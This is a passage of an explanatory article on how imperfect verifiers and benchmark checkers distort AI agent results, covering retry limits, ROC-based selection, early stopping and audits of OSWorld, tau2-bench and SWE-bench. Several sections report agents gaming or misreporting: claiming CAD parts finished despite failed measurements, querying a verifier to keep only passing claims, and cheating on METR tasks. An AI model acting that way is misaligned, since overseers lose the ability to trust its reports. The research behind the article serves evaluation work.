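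Tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks in the analysis, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the original tests were correct. The larger suites also reject some correct programs, as the earlier MBPP audit showed, so the true ceilings may be higher than measured. Stroebl and colleagues removed 28 MBPP tasks on which every program that passed the original tests failed the larger suite, but less obvious faults may remain.

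The models included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Code Llama and Cohere's Command family, all from 2024 or earlier. The exact gaps between them are weak evidence about current models, but the formula applies to any model that uses a verifier with false positives.

### When a wrong result has a price

So far, delivering a wrong program has counted the same as delivering none. Stroebl and colleagues also scored each correct program as 1, delivering nothing as 0, and each wrong program as a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. They assumed that generating programs was free. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all.

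A fixed limit on attempts makes sense because each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard. In a simplified model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results, 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard. Each attempt has an 87% chance of success on an easy task and a 13% chance on a hard one. The verifier accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The probabilities for each attempt, given that the verifier rejected all the earlier ones, are as follows.

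| Attempt | Task is hard | Verifier accepts a correct program | Verifier accepts a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| Second | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| Third | 97% | 15% | 21% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, a third attempt does more harm than good on average, so the agent should stop after two. If a wrong program does twice as much harm, the agent should stop after one. The best limit varied between the real models. Acceptances of wrong programs rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for Code Llama and Command, and the researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference.

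By the same reasoning, the shop should deliver an accepted refund if the odds that it is correct exceed the cost of a wrong refund divided by the value of a correct one. Those odds are 6.75 to 1 for requests on which the agent succeeds 60% of the time, and 1 to 2 for the hard ones. If a wrong refund costs twice what a correct one is worth, the shop should deliver accepted refunds for the easier requests and send the hard requests to its staff. It can't always tell in advance which requests are hard, but two or three rejections in a row suggest that one is, and are a good reason to stop trying.

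### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Many verifiers return a score, and the developer chooses the threshold for acceptance. A stricter threshold lowers the FPR but raises the FNR. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the share of correct attempts accepted (1 − FNR) on the vertical axis.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, analysed two ways to use such scores. Rejection sampling generates attempts until one scores above the threshold. Best-of-N generates a fixed number of attempts and delivers the one with the highest score. For a given task, the accuracy of both methods depends only on the agent's chance of success and the verifier's ROC curve. As the number of attempts grows, both approach the same limit, and if the curve starts at the origin, that limit is

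$$\frac{a \times s}{a \times s + (1-a)}$$

where s is the slope of the curve at the origin. The slope measures how many times likelier a correct attempt is than a wrong one to get one of the very highest scores. To reach 90% accuracy on the hard refunds, the shop would need a slope of 81. If some correct attempts score higher than every wrong one, the curve starts above the origin and the limit is 100%.

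A verifier that only accepts or rejects has a curve made of two straight lines. For the refund verifier, the slope at the origin is 0.90/0.20, or 4.5, which gives the same limit of one third as before. The table below gives the accuracy of best-of-N on hard requests, with ties broken at random.

| Attempts | Oracle | Refund verifier | With acceptances rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 16% | 16% |
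| 5 | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| 20 | 88% | 33% | 68% |
| No limit | 100% | 33% | 80% |

The two imperfect verifiers are equally good with two attempts, because the gain from a second attempt is J times an oracle's gain. With many attempts, their accuracies differ widely because the limit depends on the slope. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that a developer can't predict how accurate selection will be with many attempts from its accuracy with a few. In their tests on GSM8K, two Qwen3 verifiers with 4 and 32 billion parameters performed equally well with few attempts but differed noticeably with more.

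The researchers also prove that rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of attempts, provided that the ROC curve is concave, as it usually is. Their experiments on GSM8K and MATH-500 agreed, although the advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew. On individual questions, the formulas matched the measured accuracy closely. This confirms the mathematics more than it shows that the formulas can predict accuracy in advance, because the researchers estimated the ROC curves from the same 1,000 answers they used to simulate selection. For a shop, rejection sampling has the further advantage that it can end without delivering an attempt, while best-of-N always delivers one.

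The same limit can apply to training. Dorner and colleagues show that if a verifier always gives the same output the same verdict, the best policy for that reward produces exactly the outputs of rejection sampling as the KL penalty approaches zero. On the hard requests, only a third of those outputs would be correct. Rad and colleagues' more optimistic "rate, not fate" result assumes that errors are random each time, so no wrong output is guaranteed a reward.

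The limit also assumes that the agent can produce a correct attempt. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) therefore combines the ROC curve with the generator's coverage to calculate how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible policy. A developer can separate these factors by applying several verifiers to the same attempts. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) does this for programming tasks, using a filter that accepts everything, artificial verifiers that reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs, and the full set of tests. For the refund agent, the developer should use the number of tries that the shop plans to allow.

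### Stopping an episode that is going wrong

Selection usually happens after an attempt is finished, but a failing tool-using agent may take dozens of steps to finish. A verifier can score the attempt after each step and stop it early if the scores are low. But each check adds another chance of stopping an attempt that would have succeeded. If a verifier wrongly flags 5% of such attempts at each of ten steps, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 40% of them by the end.

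Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, turn the scores of any verifier into a test that limits false alarms over the whole episode:

1. Collect complete episodes with the verifier's score after each step and a label for whether the final result was correct. The individual steps need no labels.
2. Use some of these episodes to train a simple classifier for each step, which estimates the chance of success from the scores so far.
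3. Convert each estimate into the ratio M below.
4. Take the remaining successful episodes, find the highest value that M reached in each, and set the alarm threshold above nearly all of these values.
5. Flag a new episode as soon as its M exceeds the threshold.

$$M_t = \frac{1-g_t}{g_t} \times \frac{a}{1-a}$$

Here g_t is the estimated chance of success after step t, and a is the overall share of successes. M estimates how many times more likely the scores so far are in a failing episode than in a successful one. If the refund agent succeeds 60% of the time and the scores have lowered its estimated chance of success to 20%, M is 4 × 1.5, or 6.

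If M were exact, a standard theorem would provide the threshold without the fourth step: the chance that M ever reaches 1/α in a successful episode is at most α. But classifiers only estimate M, and a variant of this theoretical threshold exceeded its false alarm limit on some of the researchers' datasets. Their method sets the threshold from labelled successes instead. It guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration episodes, that the test flags at most a share α of successful episodes. The number n of successful episodes needed for the fourth step is at least

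$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

For an overall limit of 10%, the researchers set α to 9% and δ to 1%, which requires 49 successes. The refund agent would need about 82 labelled episodes to produce that many at its usual success rate, and about 490 on the hard requests. Training the classifiers takes more episodes. With too few successes, the method never raises an alarm. In the experiments, a few hundred calibration episodes in total were enough.

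In the terms used for final verdicts, this guarantee limits the FNR but not the FPR. An episode that finishes without an alarm may still have failed, and a verifier whose scores barely distinguish success from failure will miss most failures. Sadhuka and colleagues note that developers can swap the roles of success and failure to limit missed failures instead, which would suit a shop that worries more about wrong refunds than wasted attempts. Either guarantee holds only for episodes like those in the calibration set, so the shop would need new labels after retraining the agent.

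The researchers tested the method on six mathematics and question-answering datasets. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, they allowed false alarms on up to 40% of successful episodes. Their test flagged 78% of failures and 31% of successes. A simple cutoff on the verifier's raw scores flagged 84% of failures but also 60% of successes.

In one reported case, stopping early did little better than skipping problems at random. On a set of competition maths problems, the method used 84% of the original tokens, and accuracy fell from 57% to 49%, which is 86% of the original. Skipping a random 16% of the problems would have saved as many tokens and kept 84% of the accuracy. The best reported result kept up to 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

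### Agents that check their own work

An agent can also act as its own verifier by deciding when its work is finished. Rodrigues and colleagues measured how often such claims are wrong in computer-aided design. Four models from three companies wrote code for 13 mechanical parts from written specifications, three times each. A program then measured each part to check its dimensions, holes and other features. The researchers call an attempt a silent failure if the agent says it has finished and the part is a valid solid but fails at least one check.

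They compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent wrote the code once, without feedback. In the second, a program built each version and returned its measurements, and the agent could claim success only after seeing the measurements of its final version. The third split the work among a planner, a coder and a checker, all played by the same model.

| Out of 156 attempts | No feedback | Measure, then claim | Separate checker |
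|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of success | 153 | 126 | 89 |
| Correct | 98 | 121 | 85 |
| No valid part | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Silent failures | 22 | 5 | 4 |

Measuring first cut silent failures from 14.1% of attempts to 3.2% and raised the precision of claims from 64% to 96%. Without feedback, more than half of the wrong claims were about code that had produced no valid part, which running the code would have revealed. The separate checker was about as precise, but it did not approve 11 correct parts, and the coder paired with it produced valid parts less often.

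The rule for when an agent may claim success seems to matter as well as the feedback. When agents received the same measurements but could claim success for code they hadn't yet measured, precision was only 68%. Silent failures rose from 5 to 14, though this increase alone could be due to chance, and some of the runs took place three months apart.

Measurements don't help if the agent ignores them. One agent made a bushing whose 20 mm bore stopped halfway through, noted in its final reply that the bore was half the required length, and still declared the part done. Stated confidence wasn't a reliable warning either. It averaged 0.93 for silent failures, and one model reported almost complete confidence whatever the result. For the other three models, confidence separated good parts from bad ones better once the models had to measure first.

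The first version of the researchers' own oracle also had gaps. For example, it could miss a hole that didn't go all the way through a plate. The researchers added checks, including for the depth and position of features, and regraded 519 stored attempts. Eighteen verdicts changed from pass to fail and none the other way. Of the 48 silent failures in that set, 17 had previously counted as successes.

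A mechanical engineer who co-authored the study but had not written the specifications or the checks graded 81 parts without seeing the verdicts. Most disagreements concerned one bracket with an ambiguous specification. On the other parts, the engineer accepted 3 of the 18 silent failures in the sample. The main comparison holds when the bracket is excluded, since the silent failure rate is still 11.1% without feedback and 1.4% with measurements. But the study has only 13 tasks, and its rates may not carry over to other work.

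For the refund agent, the equivalent rule is that the surrounding program blocks the final message until the agent has read back the refund record. That should catch a refund the agent announced but never issued. It won't catch a rule the agent misread, because the record doesn't show what the agent should have done.

### Letting the agent consult the verifier

In the design study, the agents saw measurements but never the target values or the verdict. An agent that can ask the verifier for its verdict before finishing can keep whatever passes. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (Lee, Kim and Park, October 2026) tested this with an agent that designed machine-learning models and explained its choices. The verifier checked each stated reason by reversing the choice behind it. For example, if the agent said an input was important, the verifier removed that input, retrained the model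 and measured the drop in accuracy. The score was roughly the average drop across the agent's claims.

The study looks for four ways in which such a verifier can fail:

- It returns no usable signal.
- It has too little influence on the agent's search for anyone to tell whether it resists exploitation.
- The agent raises its average score by making fewer claims.
- The agent queries the verifier first and keeps only the claims that pass.

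Lee and colleagues measure the verifier's influence by dividing its score's average contribution to the objective by the standard deviation of the models' accuracy during the search. In their earlier setup, this pressure ratio was between 0.007 and 0.089, so the absence of exploitation there proved little. They then raised the ratio as high as 64 and still found no consistent decline in the number of claims. When they explained the scoring rule and told the agent to make fewer claims, it made 18% to 35% fewer on four of the six tasks. The agent could therefore reduce its claims but didn't discover on its own that doing so would help its score. The researchers don't regard this as evidence of robustness, because the feedback left out the number of claims and each search was short.

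Querying the verifier first had a clearer effect. On four of the six tasks, the agent made fewer claims and a larger share of them passed, although most of these changes were within the variation between repeated runs. On three tasks, the score on data kept out of the search fell by half or more. Special scoring rules for small models may explain part of the decline on two of these tasks, and results on the third varied widely between runs. The evidence is preliminary because the researchers tested their own verifier with one language model and three runs per condition.

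Letting the refund agent submit drafts to the judge until one passed would carry the same risk, because every draft would be another try, and on hard requests two thirds of the drafts that passed would be wrong. The shop should therefore let the agent read the order and the refund record as often as it likes, but limit how often it can ask for the judge's verdict.

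## Reading benchmark scores produced by imperfect checkers

A verifier usually grades an agent even if the agent never consults one. The agent's benchmark score is normally the share of its episodes that the verifier accepts, so the score reflects the verifier's mistakes. A reader who knows how often the verifier errs on that agent's episodes can correct the score.

### Correcting a score

The refund verifier accepts 62% of episodes when 60% truly succeed. Rearranging the earlier formula for the observed rate recovers the true one:

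$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{FPR}}{J} = \frac{0.62 - 0.20}{0.70} = 0.60$$

The corrected rate is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. The 400 labels in the earlier example put the FPR somewhere between 14% and 26%. The corrected rate would be 63% with an FPR of 14% and 56% with an FPR of 26%. Error rates also go out of date. If a new version of the agent scored 15%, the formula would give −7%, which is impossible. Unless the sample was very small, this means the old FPR no longer applies.

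A developer who has labelled a sample of the same episodes that produced the score doesn't need the formula. They can add the scaled-up counts of correct acceptances and wrong rejections, here about 539 and 61, to get 600 successes in 1,000 episodes.

If the refund verifier has the same error rates on two agents, it tends to rank them correctly but brings their scores closer together. An agent that truly succeeds 50% of the time would score 55%, and a true lead of 10 points would shrink to 7. The random variation in the scores hardly shrinks, so the lead is harder to detect. With an oracle, it takes about 190 episodes per agent to bring the 95% margin of error on the difference down to the 10-point lead. With the refund verifier, it takes about 380 to bring the margin down to the 7-point lead. A single score corrected for the verifier's errors also needs about twice as many episodes to be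 as precise as an oracle's score. With 1,000 episodes, the margin is 3.0 points for an oracle and 4.3 for the refund verifier, even if the developer knows the error rates exactly.

### When the better agent scores lower

Error rates can differ between agents, and then the order of the scores can be wrong. Suppose a second refund agent truly succeeds on only 55% of requests. Its failures are harder to spot, perhaps because it writes more confident replies, and the verifier accepts 35% of them. The FNR is still 10%. Its score is

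$$0.55 \times 0.90 + 0.45 \times 0.35 = 0.65$$

The worse agent scores 65% and the better one 62%. They would tie if the checker's FPR on the worse agent were 28% instead of 35%. Running more episodes doesn't fix the ranking, because it only narrows the interval around a misleading score. Correcting both scores with the checker's error rates on the better agent doesn't fix it either, because applying the same linear correction to both keeps their order. Correcting the worse agent's score with the error rates measured on that agent gives (0.65 − 0.35)/0.55, or about 55%.

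This can easily happen when one of the agents was trained on the verifier that later scores it, because training may have favoured failures that the verifier accepts. It can also happen when agents differ in strength. In the mathematics experiment by Zhou, Xu and colleagues, the same judge accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong solutions and 83% of a strong model's.

Labelling episodes from both agents may still not settle which is better. With 1,000 episodes and 400 labels per agent, the corrected difference is 5 points, with a margin of error of about 6. Even if an oracle checked all 2,000 episodes, the margin would be about 4. But the labels would show that the second agent's 3-point lead in the raw scores is no reason to choose it.

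### Recorded failures in computer-use benchmarks

Few benchmarks come with error rates for their checkers, so other researchers have had to measure them. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (July 2026) audited 150 public episodes that five benchmarks had scored as failures. The agents in these episodes operated websites and desktop software. GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet independently reviewed the full record of each episode, including screenshots, and judged whether the agent had really failed, the checker had rejected correct work, the task was broken, or the evidence was insufficient.

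Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the episodes without seeing the models' answers. These were the 74 on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure, and 30 on which they had agreed. The final labels came from the people for these 104 episodes and from the models' shared verdict for the other 46.

| Benchmark | Recorded failures checked | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
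|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

The 95% interval for the overall figure is 10.4% to 22.0%. WebArena marked an agent as failing even though it had correctly listed the five posts it was asked to find. One OSWorld task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. On AssistantBench, one search engine returned an error and the next search engine required proof that the user was human.

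The samples are too small to rank the five benchmarks. The audit found no wrong verdicts in WorkArena's sample, but up to about 12% of the benchmark's recorded failures could still be wrong verdicts. The labels are also uncertain. On the 104 episodes that everyone labelled, Claude judged 8% of the verdicts wrong, while one of the human groups judged 20% wrong. Without the screenshots, GPT-5.5 identified 8 cases of rejected correct work instead of 14, and Claude identified 6 instead of 10, so an audit of text logs alone would probably have made the checkers look more accurate.

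The researchers sampled only recorded failures, so they could not find false positives. Their results therefore don't show whether the benchmarks' scores are too low or too high overall.

The 10.7% figure is also different from an FNR, because it is the share of rejections that were wrong rather than the share of correct episodes that were rejected. If the same share held on a benchmark where an agent scores 60%, and every acceptance was right, the checker would have rejected about 43 correct episodes in 1,000, for an FNR of 7%. If the agent scored only 10%, the checker would have rejected about 96 correct episodes in 1,000, for an FNR of 49%, and the agent's true success rate would be nearly double its score.

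### Wrong verdicts in tool-calling benchmarks

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) checked acceptances as well as rejections. Three experts spent 89 hours in total reviewing 496 episodes from four benchmarks for tool-calling agents. They disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them (18.5%).

| Benchmark | What decides the verdict | Episodes | Wrong verdicts |
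|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Database state and required text | 112 | 9.8% |
| BFCL v4 | Form of the calls and state of a simulator | 200 | 20.0% |
| MCP-Atlas | Model judge | 89 | 13.5% |
| LiveMCPBench | Model judge | 95 | 30.5% |

The 11 errors on τ²-bench were eight wrong rejections and three wrong acceptances. Because these partly cancel out, the agent's score was only about 4.5 points too low. In one wrong rejection, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the checker looked for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In one wrong acceptance, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent passed the conversation to a human without making the return. The checker accepted this because the goal was an unchanged database. The paper lists the flight task under the benchmark's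 retail part, so its breakdown may contain other mistakes.

One agent ran the same 95 LiveMCPBench tasks 23 times. Its score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If the agent had the same chance of passing each task, and the results were independent, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points. If it always passed or always failed many of the tasks, the scores would vary much less. So either the verdicts on most tasks changed from run to run, or something such as a service outage affected many tasks at once.

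Part of the instability probably comes from the judge, which writes new criteria for every task in every run before grading the episode. But each run also used fresh attempts by the agent, so the data can't separate the judge's variation from the agent's. Either way, if two agents vary this much and each has had a single run, a difference of less than about 15 points between their scores could be chance.

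Vaghasiya and colleagues built their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, in which programs check the facts and a model judges only qualities such as how well the agent communicated. Experts agreed with 401 of its 420 verdicts, and all 19 errors were wrong rejections. The tasks and models differ from those in the audit, so the higher agreement doesn't prove that the design is better.

The checker distorted the comparison between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini. It rejected none of Sonnet's 66 successes but 6 of GPT-4o-mini's 64. Sonnet therefore led by 11 points on the benchmark's score (94% to 83%) but by only 3 points in the experts' judgement (94% to 91%).

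### Defects in the tools underneath

A checker that reads the database correctly can still give a misleading verdict if the tools that write to it are faulty. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* turned each tool's documentation into statements that a program can test. For example, a mobile-data tool in τ²-bench is documented as requiring an active phone line. The program called the tool on a suspended line and compared the stored data before and after. The tool had still added 40 gigabytes and billed the customer $80.

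Across 34 tools in four benchmarks, the researchers confirmed seven tool defects and one weakness in a grader. They had found most of these by reading the code, and used their program mainly to confirm them. In AgentDojo, they covered all 25 tools that change data, and at least five didn't work as described. The true number may be higher, because the program detected only 11 of 51 defects they planted in real tools.

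MedAgentBench, the medical benchmark, has the weak grader. Its tool reports success without writing anything, and the grader treats that message as evidence. The MedAgentBench paper documents this shortcut, but nothing the agent reads mentions it. On the 150 tasks that require a change, the grader never checks the patient record for the new entry. The 12 models' published success rates on these tasks range from 0% to 71%, and they measure whether the agent sent a request with the right content.

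A defective tool doesn't necessarily change a model's score. The researchers replayed ten reference solutions from the two parts of τ²-bench with defective tools, and none triggered a defect. They then built 1,120 telecom episodes in which the phone line is suspended before the data purchase and reactivated afterwards. The checker passed all of them with the faulty tool and failed all of them with the repaired one. The checker can therefore reward the defect, but nobody has measured how often real agents take such a path. Both defects were still present in the version the researchers audited, and they reported their findings to the maintainers in September 2026.

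### Audits by language models

Audits like these take skilled people a long time. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, gave much of the work to language models. Their system, BenchGuard, shows a model a task's instruction, reference solution, grading script and environment settings, and prompts it to look for errors and contradictions. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, BenchGuard helped find 12 defects that the benchmark's developers confirmed, even though they and nine subject experts had already reviewed the tasks several times. In one task, the instruction required molecules in SMILES, a chemical notation, but the grading script searched for drug names.

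Those 12 defects came from BenchGuard's own audit, so they can't show how many it missed. To measure this, Tu and colleagues used 50 bioinformatics tasks from BIXBench that experts had independently reviewed, fixing 24 problems. Five models together pinpointed 20 of them, and the best single model found 13. The whole audit cost $14.38. Another model matched the findings to the experts' revisions, and using two alternative models for this step gave 19 and 17 matches instead of 20.

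The low price doesn't include the human work of sorting the findings. The five models produced 383 findings, counting duplicates, and 272 of these did not match an expert's revision. Most of the unmatched findings were harmless remarks or disagreements about method, but 24 pointed to possible defects in five tasks. In one of these tasks, the reference solution silently dropped two samples from the data. Every model noticed this, but the experts had not marked it. Tu and colleagues sorted the unmatched findings in less than an hour, so the method looks worthwhile as a first pass before human review.

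Repairing a benchmark can move scores in either direction. After the ScienceAgentBench team fixed problems that BenchGuard had flagged, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 6.5% to 8.2%. A further-trained version of the model fell from 43.1% to 41.2% on another measure. Shifts this small could be partly due to chance.

### What became of older defects

A year earlier, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) assessed ten popular agent benchmarks. In the airline part of τ-bench, 38% of the tasks were deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow to be changed. An agent passed these tasks by leaving the database unchanged, so one that returned empty replies scored 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. On OSWorld, changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser,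 which lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points.

Later versions haven't removed these kinds of error. The OSWorld episodes in the July 2026 audit came from a revised version, OSWorld-Verified, and 10 of the 57 recorded failures were still wrong. Inaction can still earn a pass in τ²-bench, as it did for the agent that handed over its customer without returning the orders. However, the old percentages don't apply to the new versions, so they aren't a valid basis for correcting current scores.

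### Passing tests and satisfying maintainers

SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The agent writes a code change, called a patch, and the project's tests check whether it works. People screened the tasks beforehand, and the research institute Epoch AI once estimated that only 5% to 10% were flawed.

OpenAI's February 2026 audit suggests a higher figure. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, an article on the news site The Decoder, reports that OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, without counting any flaws in the other 362.

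OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The two faults may reinforce each other. If a test requires a detail that the problem description does not specify, a model that remembers the original patch can pass where a more capable model fails.

OpenAI's later audit of SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark, points to a common cause. OpenAI explains that developers write tests to check one particular change, not to define what every correct solution must do.

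Some patches also pass the tests even though the maintainers responsible for the code would reject them. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organization METR asked maintainers to review patches by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. According to The Decoder, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches, and many of their objections concerned faults in how the code worked, not its style.

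Maintainers also reject some good work, so the researchers included human-written patches known to be good in the review, according to LeadDev. The figure of one half already accounts for these rejections. It measures precision by the maintainers' standard, not the false positive rate. METR adds that the agents had no chance to revise their patches after feedback, as a human developer would, so the result doesn't show a fundamental limit on what they can do.

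A maintainer's approval is also an imperfect check. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines changes that coding agents made to speed up software. Of 30 that maintainers had accepted, 18 measurably improved performance on the main workload, and 9 made no significant difference or slowed the program down. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so they could not have shown that the change worked. A repeatable measurement is better evidence for a claim about speed than the tests or the approval.

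### Deciding how to score cheating

Some scores depend heavily on a scoring rule that readers may never see. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust.

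A corrected error rate cannot settle which of those numbers to use, because they depend on different definitions of success. The refund agent's developer should decide before the run whether an episode fails if the agent issues the right refund but also edits the goal record. If a different rule would change the score noticeably, the report should give both results and the number of episodes affected.

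### Control runs

Constructed attempts with known verdicts, like those for the cracked kettle, can test a benchmark's checker too.

| Control run | Expected score | Likely cause of a different score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that does nothing | Close to 0% | Some tasks reward inaction |
| Reference solution | 100% | The task is broken, or the checker rejects its own answer |
| Alternative valid solutions | 100% | The checker accepts only one route or format |
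| Plausible wrong solutions | 0% | The checker overlooks a requirement |

An agent that does nothing will score above zero on a benchmark where some requests should be refused. If 80 of 1,000 refund requests should be refused, a checker that looks only at the database will give this agent 8%. The checker gives the same credit for ignoring a customer as for correctly applying the refund rules, so the developer should report results on those 80 requests separately or also require a reply that explains the refusal.

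Running the reference solution on every task finds broken tasks with little effort, and Zhu and colleagues recommend an automatic solver for this purpose. This check is a weak test of everything else, because the checker's author usually had that solution in mind. In τ²-bench, the replayed reference solutions used the faulty tools but never met the conditions that trigger the defects.

Correct alternative solutions are a better test of whether a checker wrongly rejects answers. Some should come from people or agents that haven't seen the reference solution. Even if the checker accepts all of 60 independent alternatives, it could still reject up to about 5% of such solutions.

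### Figures to report

None of these control runs gives the error rates on a particular agent's episodes, which require labels from that agent. A report that compares agents should therefore include:

- **The raw score**, with the number of tasks, the number of complete runs and the spread between runs.
- **Both error rates for each agent**, with the number of labelled acceptances and rejections behind them.
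- **The corrected score and its interval**, including the uncertainty in the error rates.
- **The control results**, along with the number of broken tasks and whether the score leaves them out.
- **The rules for cheating and abstentions**, and the score under any reasonable alternative.
- **The versions** of the tasks, tools, checker and any model that acts as judge or plays the customer.
- **The full records**, including tool results and screenshots, so that others can repeat the audit.

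If the shop can afford labels for only two agents on a long list, it should choose the two it is most likely to deploy. For the rest, it can publish the raw scores without claiming that small differences mean anything.

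## Testing beyond the process that generated the training tasks

Even a score corrected for the checker's errors describes only the tasks the agent attempted. For tool-using agents, those tasks increasingly come from a task generator, a process that makes tasks, databases, tools, simulated users and often the checkers. Many generators rely on language models, because training can use thousands of tasks and people write them slowly. The simplest test is to train the agent on a random share of the generated tasks and report its score on the rest. This catches an agent that has memorized its training tasks, but it can't show how the agent would do on other kinds of task.

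### What a random held-out split measures

Suppose that the refund agent, after training, succeeds on 90% of 500 held-out requests from the shop's generator, and that the checker is an oracle. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how far this score can be from p, the agent's success rate over everything the generator could make:

$$P(|\text{score} - p| \ge \epsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

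With n at 500, setting the right-hand side to 5% gives an ε of 0.061. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is within about 6 points of 90%. This holds for any agent and any generator, as long as the held-out tasks are independent draws and played no part in training. (The usual approximation for a rate near 90% gives a tighter margin, just under 3 points.)

Now suppose that 30% of real requests are of kinds that the generator never makes, such as refunds to gift cards or for orders split between two payments. If x is the agent's success rate on those requests, then

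$$\text{real success} = 0.70 \times 0.90 + 0.30 \times x$$

The held-out tasks contain no information about x, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so the real success rate could be anywhere from 63% to 93%. Testing on 50,000 generated requests would reduce the Hoeffding margin to 0.6 points but would not narrow this range.

A small sample of the missing requests helps much more. If the agent succeeds on 40 of 100 such requests, the estimate of real success is 75%. The margin of error on the 40% is about 10 points, but it adds only 3 points to the margin on the total, because these requests make up 30% of the traffic. At $2 per review, the sample costs $200.

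Even the lower limit of 63% assumes that the generator mixes requests in the same proportions as real customers do. Suppose half of its requests are simple and half are complicated, and the agent succeeds on 98% of the simple ones and 82% of the complicated ones. If four fifths of the corresponding real requests are complicated, the agent's overall success rate on those real requests is 85%, and the lower limit drops to 60%.

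Reusing a held-out set also inflates the score. If a developer tests ten equally good versions of the agent on the same 500 requests and keeps the highest scorer, that version's score will be about 2 points too high on average.

### When the checker comes from the same process

The example so far has assumed that the checker is an oracle, but the generator that makes the tasks often makes the checker too. Suppose the refund agent skipped the customer's confirmation in 15% of the held-out episodes that the checker accepted. The final-state check can't detect this error. The agent's true success rate on generated requests would then be 76.5% instead of 90%, and the range for real requests would be 54% to 84%.

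The held-out score does not reveal this problem, because the blind spot affects training and held-out requests equally and the agent scores about 90% on both. A developer who compares the two scores will correctly conclude that the agent has generalized, but its habit of skipping the confirmation has generalized too. Zhang's study of incomplete programming tests avoided this problem by scoring every model with a larger test suite.

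A generator can also produce reference solutions that don't match their tasks. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator in which language models invent the tools, simulate their responses and write the tasks. In one example, a customer returns two units with defective screens. According to the task description, she requested an exchange, but the reference solution refunds her $649.48 and puts the defective units back into stock. A checker that followed this solution would fail an agent that sent her replacements. If a generator makes the same mistake regularly, its held-out tasks contain the mistake as often as its training tasks do, and an agent that has learned to make it outscores one that hasn't.

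The same example is unlike anything a customer would write, because its description gives the warehouse address, the name of the email template and the accounting code for the refund. An agent that trains on such requests gets little practice in finding out what it hasn't been told.

Quality filters narrow the tasks further. When Castellani and colleagues' system builds a task, it accepts each step only after an agent completes it, and it rewrites any step the agent fails. This removes impossible tasks, but it probably also removes some possible tasks that are too hard for that agent, which would then be missing from any held-out split too.

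### How a generator comes to define the task

A set of puzzle generators from 2024 shows this narrowing unusually clearly. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (Hodel, 2024) presents two programs for each of the 400 training puzzles. The generator produces at least 10,000 new pairs of grids per puzzle, and the verifier computes the second grid of a pair from the first. Hodel keeps a pair only if the two programs agree on the second grid.

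Checking that the two programs agree is a good way to catch programming mistakes. But the same person wrote both from the same reading of the puzzle, so they will also agree wherever that reading is wrong. The filter also discards every pair on which the verifier's answer differs from the generator's, so the verifier's measured error rate on the remaining pairs is zero by construction, even if the verifier was wrong on the discarded ones.

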